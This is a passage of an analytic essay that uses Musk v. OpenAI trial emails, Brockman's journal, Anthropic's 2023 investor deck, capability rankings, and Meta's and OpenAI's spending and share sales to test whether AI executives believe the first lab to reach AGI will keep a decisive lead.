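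The verdict therefore concerns what Musk knew and when. It doesn't settle whether the founders deceived him, because a donor who sues too late loses either way. Even a ruling on the merits would have dealt with the founders' promises about the nonprofit, and they could have broken all of them while sincerely believing that the first company to reach AGI would win a decisive prize.

### "Someone other than Google"

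On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", so it would be better for "someone other than Google" to develop it first. Google owned DeepMind, then the leading lab working on AGI. Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the staff would earn something like start-up pay if it worked. Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation.

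Altman sent Musk a fuller plan on 24 June. The lab would aim "to create the first general AI" and use it to give individuals more power, which he called the distributed version of the future and said seemed safest. Five people, including Altman, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide how to use the technology when the right use was unclear. Musk answered, "Agree on all".

These emails suggest that Altman thought it mattered a great deal who built AGI first. They contain no claim that the first developer would keep its lead for good, and no mention of a fortune for one firm. In fact, Altman wanted the researchers' financial reward to be "uncorrelated to what they build".

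However, Altman also wanted something from Musk. In the June email, he asks Musk to visit the researchers once a month or, failing that, to support the project publicly, which would help with recruiting. Musk already feared Google's lead, so an ambitious founder who didn't care who came first might have sent him a similar email. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a believer had a 60% chance of sending such an email and an unbeliever seeking Musk's support had a 40% chance. An outsider who started at even odds should then put the chance that Altman meant it at only 60%.

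In the June email, Altman also planned how to present a public statement. He and Musk had been discussing an open letter on regulating AI, and Altman suggested holding it back until the lab was running, then releasing it with a message saying that the new work had made him think about what constraints the world needed. He may well have wanted the regulation, since he had told Musk in May that the project would "aggressively support" it, but the message would have given a false account of how he came to want it.

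Musk's emails are better evidence of what he believed, because he was funding OpenAI. In February 2016 he guessed that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years. When Brockman asked how much to offer recruits, Musk told him to offer more. He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy".

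That same month Sutskever, the lab's chief scientist, told Musk, one of its largest donors, "We can't build AI today because we lack key ideas", and warned that a result big enough to change the field would be hard, risky and slow. This implied that the danger was less pressing than Musk feared and that success would take longer. Sutskever gained nothing obvious by saying so, and he could have agreed with Musk if the other founders had simply been exploiting Musk's fears to keep his money coming.

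### Messages for recruits

The founders candidly discussed how to make the lab attractive. On 22 November 2015 Brockman sent Musk a draft of the announcement and said it should appeal to researchers, "or at least the subset we want to hire". He hoped to shift the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company", which he called the best way to become a leading research institution.

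Musk wanted the announcement to win over the public as well. He argued that $100 million would sound "hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and proposed announcing a $1 billion commitment instead. "This is real," he wrote, promising to cover whatever others didn't. According to OpenAI, the nonprofit eventually raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors. On 8 December he told Altman, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent."

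So the founders chose their words for effect, but some of what they said was true. The draft warned that the outcome was uncertain and the pay low, and the pay was low. OpenAI first offered its founding researchers salaries of $175,000, plus some Y Combinator stock, and raised them by $100,000 the day after the launch because DeepMind was preparing counteroffers. Brockman recorded that Facebook's AI lab had verbally offered one colleague about $1.25 million a year. People who turn down that much money to join a new nonprofit probably believe in what it is doing.

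The private and public accounts differ most clearly on openness. On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded to his co-founders a letter arguing that publishing AI research openly could be dangerous. Sutskever replied to all three that the lab should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed. He said it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered "Yup".

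Two months later, a *Wired* fact checker asked OpenAI whether it was giving away all its research. Brockman drafted an answer and sent it to Musk for approval. He wrote that giving research away was best in the short term but might not be in the long term, for example if a technology was dangerous. This was honest about what the lab might do later, but he explained the openness by saying that the lab would always do whatever most benefited the world, and he didn't mention recruitment. OpenAI also left recruitment out of the main text of its March 2024 post, which quotes Sutskever's sentence as far as "not share the science" and replaces the rest with an ellipsis.

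The recruitment remark is evidence of strategic rhetoric about openness. It isn't evidence that Sutskever was bluffing about AGI, because his reason for becoming less open depended on taking AGI seriously. He worried that published research might help an unscrupulous developer with a lot of hardware cause a "hard takeoff", in which an AI suddenly becomes far more capable.

### "An AGI dictatorship"

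By 2017 the founders had decided that donations would not pay for AGI. On 12 July Sutskever told Musk and Brockman that in as little as four years an overnight experiment might produce AGI, given the right algorithm, and that finding that algorithm would take another two to four years. He wanted to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage" and said that, with enough funding, OpenAI had a real chance of setting the conditions under which AGI would be created.

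Sutskever was asking for money, so some suspicion is reasonable. But in the same email he promised that by the end of August, seven weeks away, OpenAI would "completely solve" the problem of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool an AI system. Researchers were still working on that problem years later. Someone who was only trying to get money would probably have avoided a promise that could be checked so soon, so Sutskever seems more likely to have been overconfident in general than insincere.

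The founders then negotiated over a for-profit company. Musk wanted to own between 50% and 60% of it, control it at first and be its chief executive. On 28 August Shivon Zilis, acting as a go-between, sent Musk a summary of what Brockman and Sutskever had told her. Their one non-negotiable demand seemed to be that nobody should ever have absolute control of AGI.

On 20 September Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts", which he and Brockman had signed. They told Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", although OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create such a dictatorship, and said it would be a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator himself.

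Nine minutes later Musk replied that he'd had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying with the nonprofit. Because Brockman and Sutskever's email made an existing donor furious, it is more persuasive evidence of what they believed than Altman's 2015 proposals, in which he told a possible donor things he wanted to hear.

They had other reasons to resist Musk. Limiting his control would leave more for them, which made the danger of a dictatorship a useful argument in the negotiation, and Brockman's journal shows that he was also thinking about money. Even so, it would have been a strange argument to use among four people who privately regarded AGI as a fundraising story. It works only if whoever controls the first AGI could gain a power that others couldn't take back, which is close to the third part of the decisive-prize claim. It doesn't depend on one firm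 taking most of the profits.

The email also contains two admissions that don't fit with steady conviction. Brockman and Sutskever wrote that they had let the idea of "financial return 2-3 years down the line" drive their decisions, and that they had not seriously considered what success would mean because it had seemed "hubristic" to do so. They compared themselves to AI experts who ignore safety because they don't really expect to build AGI. People can apparently work on AGI full time and forecast it within a decade, yet still not quite treat it as something that will happen.

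They also told Altman that his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing, and asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They had worked with him for almost two years and couldn't tell. Outsiders who judge his motives from interviews should probably be less confident than they usually are.

### Brockman's journal

The journal is the most private of these documents, and Brockman was apparently not writing it to persuade anyone. In September 2017, he called the negotiations "the only chance we have to get out from Elon". He wondered whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would choose, and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He wrote that accepting Musk's terms would ruin "our ability to choose" and "the economics".

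This shows that Brockman wanted to be rich, but it reveals little about whether he believed in a decisive prize. Zilis thought that he and Sutskever would each settle for about 6% of the company, slightly more than a tenth of Musk's share. That stake would be worth $1 billion once the company was worth about $17 billion, and Google's parent company was worth around $800 billion at the time. An ordinary successful business could have made Brockman his billion, so he could have had the same thought if he had founded a payments company.

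Most of the journal's notorious lines concern the nonprofit. After Musk's outburst, Altman wrote to him, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!", and Brockman told him through Zilis that he wanted to continue with it too. On 6 November, after talking to Sutskever, Brockman wrote that "we truly want the b-corp", a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. He continued, "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". Days later, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

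OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), published the day after the judge's order, accused Musk of cherry-picking and printed more of the entry. OpenAI says Musk wanted Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit by accepting certain terms, including two more board seats for him, and that they declined because they thought it would be deceptive to accept and then start a for-profit without him. It also says that Musk's staff knew Brockman and Sutskever preferred a for-profit, and that Musk had wanted one himself. According to notes of a call in September, he asked how to turn the nonprofit into a "B-corp or C-corp or something", and he registered such a company that month.

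The longer extract does support OpenAI on the word "lie". Brockman was giving himself a reason not to make a promise, and his next lines draft a more candid statement about the lab's concerns and its need to see how fundraising went. The Next Web was wrong to report that he had called the nonprofit mission "a lie". But the context does less for another line, in which he predicts a nasty fight and says of Musk that "his story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". The word "correctly" is hard to explain away. In January 2018 Brockman was still telling Musk that they should "try our best to remain a non-profit", under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called "our biggest tool". (On the September call, Musk too had said that keeping the moral high ground was "absolutely vital".)

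Brockman's private writing about the nonprofit conflicted with what he told Musk, though it falls short of a confession of fraud. The conflict is almost no evidence of whether he believed in AGI. Someone who thought AGI was coming and would cost billions to reach would have wanted a company that could raise billions, but so would someone who just wanted to be rich.

One passage bears on what Musk believed. Brockman recorded Zilis's view that Musk would never risk his personal fortune on OpenAI because he wouldn't give up on Mars. If Musk really thought AGI would come first and "be the craziest thing and change everything", Brockman asked, "then why not?" Like an outsider, Brockman was looking for a costly signal of Musk's belief, and he didn't see one.

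The test is a little unfair to Musk, because even a believer has little reason to fund a lab he expects to lose, and Musk rated OpenAI's chances very low. By January 2018 he was telling the others that they were on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and that December he put their probability of mattering at "0%. Not 1%". If that was his honest estimate, he could have believed in an enormous prize and still given OpenAI nothing. (He later founded his own lab, xAI.) Still, Brockman's question suggests that he took AGI seriously in private, since Musk's reluctance to pay would hardly have puzzled Brockman if he had considered it a sales pitch.

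### Why anyone's lead would last

Of these papers, Musk's January 2018 email comes closest to the full decisive-prize claim. He wrote that without dramatic action, "everyone except for Google will be consigned to irrelevance". Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher whom Musk had hired for Tesla, explained why in an email to him that night. He argued that good ideas would not keep a lab ahead, because rivals could copy any published advance in algorithms almost immediately. Scale might, and Google had far more money and computing power than anyone else.

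This theory requires only that one company can go on outspending the rest, whereas the one executives usually give now relies on AI that improves itself. It fails as soon as a competitor finds a rich enough backer. Musk and Karpathy also wanted OpenAI to attach itself to Tesla and use Tesla's profits to fund its work. Musk may have believed everything he said about Google, but his offer sounded better if OpenAI's position looked hopeless.

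Altman was looking for other backers. In March 2018 Zilis told Musk that four or five large companies might invest. If OpenAI reached "some semblance of money-making AGI", they would get back at most 50 times what they put in. She wrote that they seemed willing "just for access reasons". If she was right, they didn't need to believe in a decisive prize to invest, so Altman didn't need to convince them of one.

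That August Altman told Musk that he probably wouldn't take any shares in the new company. According to PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case*, he added that he might want some if it turned out that they were building "something valuable" and not AGI. Someone who expected AGI to make its owners extremely rich, and who wanted to be one of them, would have wanted shares especially if the company was building AGI. Altman was writing to a suspicious donor, which weakens the evidence. But he did go without shares, if Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) is right that his only stake is an indirect one through Y Combinator.

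### Chosen papers, and old ones

Lawyers for Musk and OpenAI chose most of the emails and journal entries that the public has seen. Musk's lawyers looked for signs that the founders had deceived him about the nonprofit, and OpenAI's looked for signs that Musk wanted control. Outsiders have read only a few of the journal's hundreds of pages. Other important conversations took place by phone or in person, and the only record is someone's notes, if there is one at all.

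The selection of papers matters less for questions about belief in AGI than for questions about the nonprofit, because neither side had much reason to choose papers that made the founders look like believers in a decisive prize. Musk's lawyers even had some reason to do the opposite, since a message in which Altman or Brockman laughed at the idea of AGI would have been strong evidence that they had tricked a frightened donor. The published papers include no such message, but that is only modest evidence that none exists, because Musk's case also rested on AGI being real and dangerous, so his lawyers may not have looked very hard. PC Gamer's Rich Stanton, who read the trial exhibits and thought Musk had a point about the nonprofit, got the impression that almost everyone at OpenAI was obsessed with Hassabis and the control he might gain.

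Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, also testified at the trial that Altman is not always truthful, and former directors said they had removed him in 2023 partly because of concerns about his honesty. Altman conceded that at times in his life he hadn't told the truth. This testimony is a reason to give less weight to his unsupported statements, including those about AGI, though it doesn't show which of his statements are false.

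The documents' age limits their value as evidence more than their selection does. They make it unlikely that OpenAI's founders invented their fear of a single winner once there were billions to raise, because the founders were already expressing it to one another when the lab was a small nonprofit. But less than two years after the launch, when profits were still hypothetical, Brockman and Sutskever admitted that the prospect of them was an influence. The Next Web now puts OpenAI's value at $852 billion. People can keep a belief they formed sincerely because it has become profitable, and nothing written in 2017 can show whether that happened here.

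Altman testified in May 2026 that the founders had felt no single person should control AGI, which agrees with what Brockman and Sutskever wrote in 2017. But Google, the rival they feared most, did not keep its lead. In early 2019 OpenAI had about 100 employees, and a few months earlier Musk had put its chance of mattering against Google at zero. It went on to release ChatGPT and become one of the leading labs. That should have made a founder who followed the evidence less sure that a lead in AI lasts, unless he had some reason to think AGI would be different.

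## Anthropic's 2023 pitch to investors

On 6 April 2023 the news site TechCrunch described a slide deck that Anthropic, then two years old, had prepared for investors. Anthropic hoped to raise as much as $5 billion over two years. It expected to spend $1 billion within 18 months on a model tentatively called Claude-Next, which would be ten times as capable as the most powerful AI then available. Anthropic wrote that such models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy". It believed that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

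Executives seldom put a date on a claim like this. Because Anthropic did, outsiders can start to check it.

### How the lead was supposed to last

The deck implied two ways a lead could grow. A lab with the best model can sell it to companies that would otherwise pay people to do the work, then spend the revenue on chips to train a better model. The lab can also use its model to write code and run experiments, which speeds up work on the next one. A rival that falls behind in one generation of models has less money and slower research in the next.

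Anthropic told investors that very valuable AI was a few years away and that those who built it first would keep their lead. That is most of the decisive-prize claim, but Anthropic wrote "companies", in the plural, and didn't say that one firm would take most of the money.

"Anyone" can be read in two ways. On the stronger reading, even the closest rivals can't overtake whichever lab is in front at the end of 2026. On the weaker one, a handful of labs pull ahead of the rest but may keep overtaking each other. The weaker reading suited Anthropic, which was then behind OpenAI, because it only had to promise investors a place in the leading group. It also fits better with what Anthropic had said a month earlier in an essay on safety, that it did not wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities, since a lab could try to keep level with the leaders without passing them and still expect outsiders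 to fall behind.

Anthropic may not have known how far ahead OpenAI was. According to TechCrunch, Anthropic expected Claude-Next to need on the order of 10^25 computing operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 to train GPT-4, which had come out three weeks before the article. So Anthropic was planning to use roughly as much computing power on Claude-Next as OpenAI had already used on GPT-4.

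### Who has led since

Epoch combines more than fifty tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in early 2024. No later model has led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven* counts 17 changes of leader since then, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks.

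That count overstates how often the lead changes between companies, because labs often break their own records. Globaia, which uses the same index, counts only 12 times since March 2023 that the record passed from one lab to another. Epoch's scores for January 2025 to June 2026 show four such changes. Google took the record from OpenAI in March 2025, lost it in April, regained it in November and lost it again in December. (In a slightly earlier version of Epoch's scores, Google also led for two weeks in early 2026.) Between April and November 2025, OpenAI kept the record by releasing a series of models that each broke it.

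None of Anthropic's public models held the record in those 18 months, although Claude Fable 5 came within 0.3 points of it in June 2026, a margin much smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's best public models were tied at about 174 by 26 November.

The top score had risen by about 13 points in less than six months, after climbing about 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024. One would expect faster progress if AI had begun to help build AI, but the stronger reading also requires one lab to pull away, and the two labs sped up together. The index leaves out unreleased models, however, so one of them could have a larger lead than outsiders can see.

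The companies' relative valuations changed more sharply. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and OpenAI at $852 billion in March. On 28 May, Anthropic announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic leapfrogs OpenAI with a record $965 billion valuation*). By July, private share trades implied valuations of $1.2 trillion for Anthropic and $908 billion for OpenAI, though Dina (2026) notes in *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* that almost nobody would sell Anthropic shares. OpenAI's next private round valued it at $1.25 trillion, about the same as Parekh's late-November figure for Anthropic's traded shares.

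Anthropic passed OpenAI in May by selling a coding tool, Claude Code, to businesses, even though OpenAI still had the highest-scoring public model. 凤凰网科技's *领先优势丧失、上市蒙阴影，OpenAI如何被Anthropic反超？* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, blames OpenAI's fall on Altman's decision to bet on ChatGPT subscriptions when the larger opportunity lay with software developers and their employers. If that is right, OpenAI lost ground through an ordinary business mistake despite its technical lead.

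Part of the deck's mechanism did work for Anthropic. Its sales were running at $10 billion a year at the end of 2025, more than $47 billion by May and $81 billion by late November, and it has committed about $895 billion to future computing power. But OpenAI has also been able to pay for the next round. It was heading for about $70 billion a year in sales and had committed about $750 billion to future computing power.

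### Outsiders who caught up, and one who fell back

The weaker reading has held up better, though outsiders are not far behind. Many of them release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch found in May 2026 that the best of these had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. In October it put the lag in cyber skills at six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

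*How far behind are open models?* gives a longer estimate, putting the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private figure is more trustworthy, since developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. But even ten months is shorter than GPT-4's one-year lead, which rivals closed.

Some of the companies that caught up barely existed when Anthropic wrote the deck. Musk announced xAI three months after TechCrunch's article. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reproduces a March 2026 ranking based on people's votes between pairs of answers. Anthropic led with 1,503, followed by xAI at 1,495, Google at 1,494 and OpenAI at 1,481. If the scores work like chess ratings, voters would prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's only about 53% of the time, and to the Chinese lab DeepSeek's, which scored 1,424, about 61% of the time.

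In July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released an open-weight model called Kimi K3. It beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests whose results Moonshot published, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Moonshot chose those tests, so the comparison probably favors its model.

But xAI's record also supports Anthropic's pitch. On Epoch's index, its Grok 4 matched OpenAI's o3 in July 2025. The version it released in April 2026 scored slightly below GPT-5, which was then eight months old. By that measure, xAI had joined the leading group and then slipped. It has since agreed to supply Anthropic with computing power for a reported $1.25 billion a month. Selling computing power to a rival would be strange if xAI thought second place was worthless, unless it badly needed the cash.

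By late 2026 people were describing a very small leading group, but they disagreed about who was in it. Parekh called the frontier a "two-horse race" between OpenAI and Anthropic. Eight days later Pejic (2026) used the same phrase in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, but described OpenAI as caught in a "down-round trap", meaning it might have to sell shares for less than its last investors paid.

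### How the prediction could still come true

Anthropic said that nobody would catch up with the leaders in the cycles after 2025 and 2026, and those cycles have hardly begun. Outsiders can already check whether the leaders have the large lead that was supposed to make them impossible to catch. A lead of four to ten months doesn't look large, but it could still become so if AI speeds up research enough.

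In February 2026 Amodei told Patel that coding models were making Anthropic's work perhaps 15–20% faster, up from about 5% six months earlier. A lab that works 20% faster than an otherwise equal rival moves ahead by about 2.4 months of progress each year. If tools also make the rival 15% faster, that gain shrinks to about two weeks. Amodei conceded that Anthropic can't entirely stop competitors from using its models in their own work. The leading lab's advantage would therefore grow quickly only if the speed-up became much larger and the lab kept most of it to itself.

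The weaker version would look right if, by 2029 or so, open-weight models were years behind the frontier instead of months and no new lab had reached it. For the stronger version, one lab would also have to keep the lead for several generations while its nearest rivals fell further behind. The reason outsiders fell behind would matter too. If they couldn't borrow enough to build data centres, Anthropic's prediction would have come true, but the surviving labs would still have to compete with each other.

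### Did Anthropic believe it?

If the prediction fails, that won't show that Anthropic doubted it in 2023, because rivals would have caught up whether or not the company was sincere. A bad forecast is evidence of insincerity only if the forecaster could see at the time that it was bad. The prediction was not absurd in April 2023, when GPT-4 had just begun the longest lead that any model has had on Epoch's index.

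A bigger problem is that the pitch was meant for investors. A founder asking for $5 billion has reason to say that leads will last, whether or not she believes it. The deadline also suited the pitch, because money raised over the next two years would arrive just in time for the models of 2025 and 2026, and investors who hesitated might miss their last chance.

The date is some evidence that Anthropic meant the prediction, because a bluffer would often prefer one that nobody could check. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a believer in Anthropic's position had a 40% chance of writing that sentence and an unbeliever had a 30% chance, an outsider who started at even odds should put the chance that Anthropic meant it at about 57%.

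Even that may be generous. Anthropic wrote the deck for investors and couldn't have been sure the public would hold it to the date. Investors who bought shares in 2023 have seen the company's value rise so far that they have little reason to complain about one sentence, so a wrong prediction would damage the founders' reputations much less.

Anthropic's later statements are milder. Patel asked Amodei why, if better AI helps a lab build still better AI, the leading labs were "just shifting around the podium every few months". Amodei replied that the speed-up had until recently been too small to matter, and that he saw "an advantage that's gradually growing", like a snowball. He was describing the same mechanism as the deck, but he didn't draw the deck's conclusion from it. His forecast of a market shared by three or four firms contradicts the stronger reading of the deck but not the weaker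 one.

Either the evidence or his incentives could explain Amodei's change of tone. Rivals had kept catching up for three years, which may have changed his mind. But in 2023 Anthropic also needed to persuade investors that the race would soon be over. By 2026 it was a leading company that might have to answer to competition authorities, and Amodei joked that his lawyers never want him to say the word "monopoly".

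Anthropic kept telling investors that it was ahead. *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), a summary of a June 2026 interview, quotes Amodei as calling the company "very far ahead". According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic stressed its lead over OpenAI when it met prospective investors that summer, before listing its shares. But being ahead is a much weaker claim than being impossible to catch. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* also described Anthropic as ahead, though it warned that the lead "could be fleeting" and called a winner-take-all market unlikely.

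Amodei's spending decisions are better evidence of what he believed by 2026. He told Patel that if he bought $1 trillion of computing power a year for 2027 and revenue came to only $800 billion, nothing could save Anthropic from bankruptcy. So he had bought less, and accepted that Anthropic might be unable to serve all its customers. When Patel objected that the extra computing power would matter if a competitor bought it, Amodei answered that the competitor might go bankrupt first.

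Amodei made these choices during the period that the deck had called decisive. Someone who believed that no one could ever catch up with the maker of the best 2026 model should have been willing to accept a larger risk of bankruptcy, because coming second would be nearly as bad. Amodei's caution makes more sense if he expected several labs to survive and wanted Anthropic to be one of them.

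## Meta's spending on superintelligence and share sales at OpenAI

Amodei limits what Anthropic spends on computing power because a wrong guess could bankrupt it. Mark Zuckerberg has been bolder at Meta, which has a huge advertising business to absorb his mistakes. In September 2025 he told the journalist Alex Heath that AI was quite possibly a bubble. Molla, in *Zuckerberg*, quotes him as saying that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that "the risk is higher on the other side."

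Zuckerberg said a company that built too slowly could be "out of position" if superintelligence came early, according to Briefly's *Mark Zuckerberg says he'd rather risk 'misspending a couple of hundred billion'*. He expected the technology to create more value than any other in history, but he didn't say whoever got there first would keep the lead or that one firm would take most of the money. He sounds most like an executive who believes the decisive-prize claim a little, except that he mentioned his doubts in public.

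His admission looks like a statement against interest, since Meta's shareholders would bear most of the loss. But Meta was recruiting AI researchers that year, and they would probably like to work for someone willing to waste $200 billion on their field.

### What Meta has spent

Meta's capital spending rose from $19.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or from 38% to 54% of its quarterly revenue (Gerut, 2026, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). Meta expects to spend between $135 billion and $145 billion in 2026 as a whole. Analysts had predicted about $140 billion, almost double the 2025 figure, which implies that Meta spent a little over $70 billion in 2025.

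Zuckerberg's largest promise is harder to interpret because only part of it is a bet on superintelligence. Meta committed at least $600 billion to the United States through 2028, but Fortune (2025) notes that this covers its American business operations, including new hires, as well as data centres.

Meta also made researchers multi-million-dollar job offers in 2025. In Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab*, Heath describes seeing a couple of dozen of them working beside Zuckerberg's desk that September. If Meta paid 24 people $20 million each (an invented figure), the total would be $480 million, about a third of one per cent of its capital spending for 2026. A company that has already decided to buy the chips would be foolish to economise on the people who know how to use them. OpenAI also pays heavily, with stock awards averaging $1.5 million per employee, according to Fore (2026), in *OpenAI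 is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*. So Meta's pay offers add little evidence beyond its spending on chips.

Meta was trying to catch up. It didn't release Muse Wonder, which it calls its first frontier model, until October 2026. It had let anyone download its earlier Llama models, which suggests that it didn't consider a small technical lead very valuable at the time. If Zuckerberg had thought the leaders of 2025 were already out of reach, he would have had little reason to start spending so much. He could still have believed that catching up would become impossible once someone reached superintelligence.

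Zuckerberg's public pitch for superintelligence is milder than his spending would suggest. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI 'superintelligence'*, asked why the pitch felt so underwhelming. Meta still describes its goal as "personal superintelligence for everyone", which sounds like a consumer product. In August 2026 Zuckerberg published an essay that called concentration the biggest risk from AI, as Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. If he fears concentration, he presumably thinks it could happen. But the warning also suits Meta's interests, because Meta is behind and would benefit from any policy that restrained the leaders.

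### How little belief $200 billion requires

Suppose that winning the race to superintelligence would be worth $5 trillion to Meta, and that trying costs $200 billion, which is wasted if Meta loses. (The $5 trillion is invented, but the $200 billion is based on Zuckerberg's couple of hundred billion.) The attempt pays on average if its chance of success is more than 200/5,000, or 4%. So an executive who was 95% sure of wasting the money should still spend it.

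The 4% is the chance that the prize exists and that Meta wins it. If Zuckerberg thought Meta had a one in four chance of winning whatever prize there was, he would need to think the prize at least 16% likely to exist, and 16% is still far from conviction.

Outsiders can therefore infer only a minimum level of belief from an executive's spending, and that minimum is low. On these figures, Zuckerberg would have to spend more than $2.5 trillion before an outsider could infer that he thought success more likely than not. Gerut cites a forecast that technology companies together will spend $790 billion on infrastructure in 2026, so no chief executive could spend enough to prove that he was sure.

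The break-even probability falls further if the data centres have another use. If Meta could earn back $100 billion by using them to sell advertising, it would risk only the other $100 billion, and the probability would drop to 2%. If it could earn back the full $200 billion, Zuckerberg should build them even if he didn't believe in the decisive prize.

### What the advertising might pay for

Revenue growth from AI could realistically cover the cost of Meta's equipment. If Meta spends $140 billion in a year on equipment that lasts five years, that comes to $28 billion a year. Meta (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $64.6 billion, up $13.4 billion from a year earlier. That increase is equivalent to about $53 billion a year. If AI caused slightly more than half of it, the added revenue would cover the equipment, but not the electricity or staff. Meta would then need a similar gain to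 justify the next year's spending.

MediaPost's *Meta Q3* (2026) reports that Meta showed more advertisements and charged more for them. Outsiders can't tell how much of this was due to AI, but an executive could decide to build more data centres based on these results without considering superintelligence. Demand from cloud customers gives Amazon and Alphabet a simpler reason to build, and both cited it on their earnings calls.

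Advertising doesn't seem to explain all of the spending, though. In the third quarter Meta's free cash flow, the cash left over after capital spending, fell to minus $2.1 billion from $10.6 billion a year earlier. Meta said it would move money to AI from Reality Labs, its virtual reality business, and create a new class of stock. Zuckerberg is giving up other projects and seeking outside money, so his spending is better evidence of belief than if Meta had only put spare cash into AI.

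But Zuckerberg also funded Reality Labs while it was losing money. He would probably spend heavily on any technology he found promising, even if he expected to share the profits with rivals.

### A chief executive whom shareholders can't remove

At most public companies, shareholders can replace a chief executive who wastes money, so a large investment usually means the board and several big investors at least tolerated it. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the votes. Shareholders who think he is wrong can sell, which lowers the share price, but they can't outvote him. The new stock will carry no votes, so that Meta can raise cash without weakening his control, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026).

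No one can dismiss Zuckerberg, so Meta's spending is a clearer sign of what he himself thinks. It also means fewer people have checked his reasoning. A chief executive who had talked himself into the claim would meet less resistance at Meta than almost anywhere else.

Zuckerberg has his own money at stake. If he owned a tenth of Meta (a round number for illustration), wasting $200 billion would cost him about $20 billion. Few people would risk that to impress an audience, but he would still be one of the richest people in the world. Most employees of AI companies have far less wealth, so their decisions about their own shares might seem a better test of belief.

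### Who sold OpenAI shares, and for how much

OpenAI's shares don't trade on a stock exchange, so its staff usually sell them when the company organises a sale. In 2024 they sold $1.5 billion worth. In October 2025 current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion to investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and T. Rowe Price, at a $500 billion valuation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valuation Reaches $500 Billion, Topping Musk's SpaceX* (2025). More than 600 people took part and received close to $11 million each, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires*.

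Only people who had held their shares for more than two years could sell. OpenAI had authorised sales of up to $10.3 billion, and eligible holders sold about 64% of that. According to Newsio (2025), a person briefed on internal discussions said that OpenAI took the low participation as a vote of confidence. But the company had originally planned to allow only $6 billion, and staff sold more than that, so participation looks low only because OpenAI raised the limit.

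In August 2026 current and former employees sold about $7 billion more in shares, this time to OpenAI itself (Calcalist, *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*). The price valued the company at $852 billion, the same as in its March funding round (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round*, 2026).

People who sold in 2025 gave up a large gain. By November 2026 OpenAI was reportedly raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, two and a half times the 2025 valuation (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Each old share has gained less than that because OpenAI has issued new shares since. OpenAI had hoped for at least $1.4 trillion but lowered its target after investors showed less interest than expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising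 Continues* (2026).

The sellers had ordinary reasons to sell, so the gain doesn't show that they lacked faith in OpenAI. Shares in a private company can leave an employee with a tax bill and no cash to pay it, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备* (2026). *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) puts share sales by OpenAI's and Anthropic's staff at $14 billion and quotes a description of such sales as "just a release valve". Those who kept their shares had ordinary reasons too. Anthropic's employees sold less in early 2026 than investors had reportedly offered to buy, and 金融界 suggests that some were waiting for a better price once the company listed.

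### Why a believer would sell

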